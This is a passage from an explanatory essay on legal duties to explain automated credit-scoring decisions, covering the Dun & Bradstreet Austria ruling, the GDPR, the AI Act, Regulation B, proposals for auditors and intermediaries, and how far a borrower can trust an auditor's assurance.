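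The judgment is less clear about how CK could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to do so. The Court replied that a separate part of the same article lets her check her personal data, but the Court gave her no way to check the calculation herself.

### Experts without a formula

In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer, two professors at Goethe University Frankfurt, doubt that the judgment helps consumers. A formula that is useless to CK might be very useful to an expert working for her. The expert could use mathematical methods to condense it into something that CK, or at least a specialist in lending, could understand. They think that by denying access to the formula, the Court rules out these simplifications and overlooks the professionals who could audit the system and help consumers sue.

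This objection may rest on too broad a reading of the judgment. The Court held that a formula alone is not a sufficient explanation, but it did not forbid courts from disclosing the formula along with an explanation. An authority or court that receives a disputed formula can decide to pass on all or part of it. Still, CK has no general right to it, so her expert could not be sure of seeing it.

Their other objection is about who chooses the counterfactual. Suppose the second lender's forest refuses a 25-year-old with one late payment and a balance at 60% of her credit limit, and that any one of these changes would have got her the loan:

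- no late payment
- a balance below 30% of her limit
- an age of 31 or over

The lender tells the applicant only that she would have got the loan without the late payment. This is true, concise and easy to understand, but it gives her no reason to suspect that her age also mattered. Langenbucher and Bauer point out that the scoring company has a conflict of interest, since a franker explanation might reveal faults in its model or help someone challenge it in court. Without access to the model, neither the consumer nor an independent observer can easily tell that the explanation was selective.

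Bordt, Finck and colleagues made a broader argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They argue that explanations produced after a model's decision, by methods such as LIME or SHAP, cannot do what the law wants from them in a dispute, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. The methods often explain the same decision differently, and each explanation depends on further choices, such as which other cases to compare the decision with. There is usually no agreed fact that makes one explanation correct, so a company can pick the version that suits it, and the other side cannot show that the choice was wrong.

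Their argument is about choosing between explanations, so proving that each one is sound, as all three counterfactuals in the example are, does not answer it. The argument is weaker when a question has only one right answer, such as whether the loan would have been approved if the applicant had been 31. Anyone who can run the model can answer that question, but the applicant has to think to ask it.

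### Duties in the AI Act and in American credit law

Other laws besides the GDPR require explanations. The EU's AI Act has two relevant articles. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The company behind the automated decision, to the person concerned | The procedure and principles actually applied | Already applies |
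| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer of a high-risk system, to the organisation using it | How to interpret and use the system's output | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with a complication |
| Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | Already applies |

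Article 13 creates a duty between businesses, so someone refused a loan gets nothing directly from it. According to Holistic AI's *Article 13*, which reproduces the text, the instructions for a system must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information". This requirement combines simplicity, completeness and soundness, but it covers only instructions for people who work with the system.

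The EU postponed Article 13 in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The rules for systems built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028.

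Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". The amendment did not postpone this article, so it applies from the Act's general starting date, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

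Borrowers may not be able to use the Article 86 right to an explanation even after a lender's decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to cases where no other EU law provides it. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive already does so for credit scoring, by entitling consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how a lender assessed them. If Górski is right, Article 86 will matter more for other decisions, such as those about jobs.

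Under Regulation B, a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, either with the refusal or when the applicant asks for them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the lender must disclose all the principal reasons it actually used, even if the applicant would not see why they matter. But it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

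A list like this is short and should be sound, but it does not tell applicants what would have changed the result, as the Court's suggestion would. It also leaves the lender some choice. The commentary allows a lender to pick the main reasons by comparing an applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. Take the applicant who scored 13 on the first lender's card, and suppose the averages are as follows:

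| | Points for late payments | Points for balance |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 9 | 4 |
| Average among people who only just qualified | 8 | 1 |
| Average among all applicants | 1 | 3 |

Compared with people who only just qualified, she is 1 point worse on late payments and 3 points worse on her balance, so her balance is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 8 points worse on late payments and 1 point worse on her balance, so the late payment is the main reason. Both methods are acceptable. The letter can mention both factors here, but if a lender uses 50 factors and lists four, its choice of comparison may determine whether the applicant learns of a particular factor. The problem Bordt and colleagues describe can therefore arise even when a model is fully transparent and simple enough to work by hand.

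### Who should look inside the model

Langenbucher and Bauer propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that could view a company's model directly. The intermediary would produce standardized explanations for individuals on request while keeping the model secret. They argue that companies would lose little secrecy, because an explanation of a single score does not usually reveal enough for anyone to reconstruct the software.

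A standard form would stop the company from choosing whichever explanation looks best in each case. It would not identify the one correct explanation, since Bordt and colleagues' argument implies that there may not be one. But a company that knew the standard method could build its model to look good under it, much as researchers have built models that make SHAP hide the most important feature, so the intermediary would also have to run other tests.

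European authorities already have some of the powers this would take. A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from a company, and its staff have a duty of secrecy. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors and order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. But the AI Office supervises only certain systems, mainly those built on a company's own general-purpose model and those within very large online platforms and search engines, so it would not supervise the second lender's forest.

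An authority may also lack the staff to use its powers. EU countries had until August 2025 to appoint authorities to supervise AI systems, but several still had not done so when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress after the 2026 amendment. An office that had to explain every refused loan in a country would need far more people than one that investigated complaints.

A cheaper arrangement is for the company to write a short explanation for the individual and give auditors the formula, the data and past decisions, much as the Austrian expert wanted. This fits the frameworks that assign different explanations to different audiences, but here the auditors also use their explanation to check the one given to the individual.

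An auditor can check one counterfactual sentence with a single run, by removing the late payment from the borrower's record and seeing whether the forest now approves her, whereas checking that a small surrogate tree always agrees with the forest may take an impractical amount of computing. But if auditors check only whether each sentence is true, a company can go on choosing true sentences that make it look good. Finding what the letter left out takes more runs. For example, the auditor could change only the borrower's age, then do the same for thousands of other applicants to see how often age alone reverses a decision.

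The auditor need not be a public official. In lawsuits about trade secrets, EU law already lets courts restrict access to confidential documents to a small group. The group must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers, who may not disclose what they learn. A similar rule for credit disputes would let an expert chosen by CK examine the formula without publishing it. That would meet much of Langenbucher and Bauer's objection that experts are shut out. However, somebody would have to pay the expert, and few people would do so over a contract worth €10 a month.

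### Justification instead of explanation

Górski would instead require lenders to justify their decisions. A technical explanation describes how a system reached a result, while a justification gives reasons for the result, based on the facts of the case, the relevant law and the contract terms, that the consumer and a supervisor can assess. Górski thinks technical explanations alone create a "regulatory fiction", because companies comply with the law on paper while consumers learn nothing they can use.

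The proposal relies on a comparison with judges. People expect a judge to give reasons for a decision, not to describe which neurons fired while making it. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot justify a ruling just by reporting the expert's opinion, and Górski argues that a bank that buys a credit score should not be able to justify a decision just by reporting the score. European guidelines on automated decisions point in this direction, since they ask companies to explain which categories of data they use and why those data are relevant.

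This would help a refused borrower contest the decision. She may be unable to argue with a listed factor such as "Your postcode lowered your score by 12 points", but she could dispute the lender's argument that her postcode is a good reason to refuse her. The Consumer Credit Directive limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant information about people's finances, so a lender might find some factors hard to defend.

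But a justification can be persuasive without being faithful, which was also the main objection to Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanations. Górski's comparison with judges partly answers this objection, because a higher court can overturn a ruling if the stated reasons are inadequate, whatever the judge was thinking. A lender's customers have no similar recourse unless someone is willing to review the decision.

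A justification alone would also fail the test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the company has to describe the procedure it "actually applied". The two duties work better together. An auditor could check whether the lender treats other people as its stated reasons imply. If the lender says it refused a 25-year-old because of her income but lends to 40-year-olds with the same income and similar records, income is probably not the real reason.

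Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a set of logical rules to guard against invented facts. The paper reports no test of whether consumers understand justifications better than explanations. It cites studies that found lawyers had trouble understanding technical explanations, which is a reason to look for an alternative but doesn't show that justifications work.

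### What an expert's assurance is worth

Suppose an auditor assures the refused borrower that the lender's letters are accurate. She then has a reason to believe a short explanation, and could decide whether to pay off her balance with less fear that the advice was wrong. She still doesn't learn how the forest works, so this does not show that she could follow a fully faithful explanation. An assurance that the lender's model is "responsible" would help her much less, because she wouldn't know which statements she could rely on.

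How much an assurance should change her mind depends on how often the auditor would give it to a company that did not deserve it. By the usual rule for updating a belief,

odds after = odds before × (share of honest companies that pass) / (share of dishonest companies that pass).

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the lender's letters are honest or dishonest. If the auditor passes 95% of honest companies and 20% of dishonest ones, a pass raises her estimate of the chance that the letters are honest from 50% to 83%. If the auditor passes 80% of dishonest companies, perhaps because the companies choose and pay for their own audits, her estimate rises only to 54%.

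She cannot measure these rates, but she can look for signs of them. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a layperson can judge experts without being able to judge their work. The evidence includes their credentials, interests and past record, and whether other experts agree with them. Agreement means little if the other experts are only repeating what the first one told them. To judge an auditor, she could find out who pays for the audit, whether the auditor has ever given a company a failing result, and whether a second auditor with separate access to the model found the same thing.

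CK's case shows that laypeople can also catch some errors themselves. Anyone who had both documents could see, without knowing the formula, that a very good score did not fit with a refusal, although an expert had to say what information would reveal the cause. A rule that gives people their own data and scores is therefore useful even if they never see the model.

An assurance about letters in general may not cover a particular borrower's letter. Suppose the auditor picks 200 letters at random, tests each one on the lender's model, and finds no errors. If 1.5% of all the letters were false, such a sample would include at least one about 95% of the time, so the true share is probably lower. But if only 10 of the 200 letters went to people under 25, the same reasoning shows only that the share in that group is probably below 26%. A 23-year-old borrower therefore has reason to ask how many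 letters to people like her the auditor checked.
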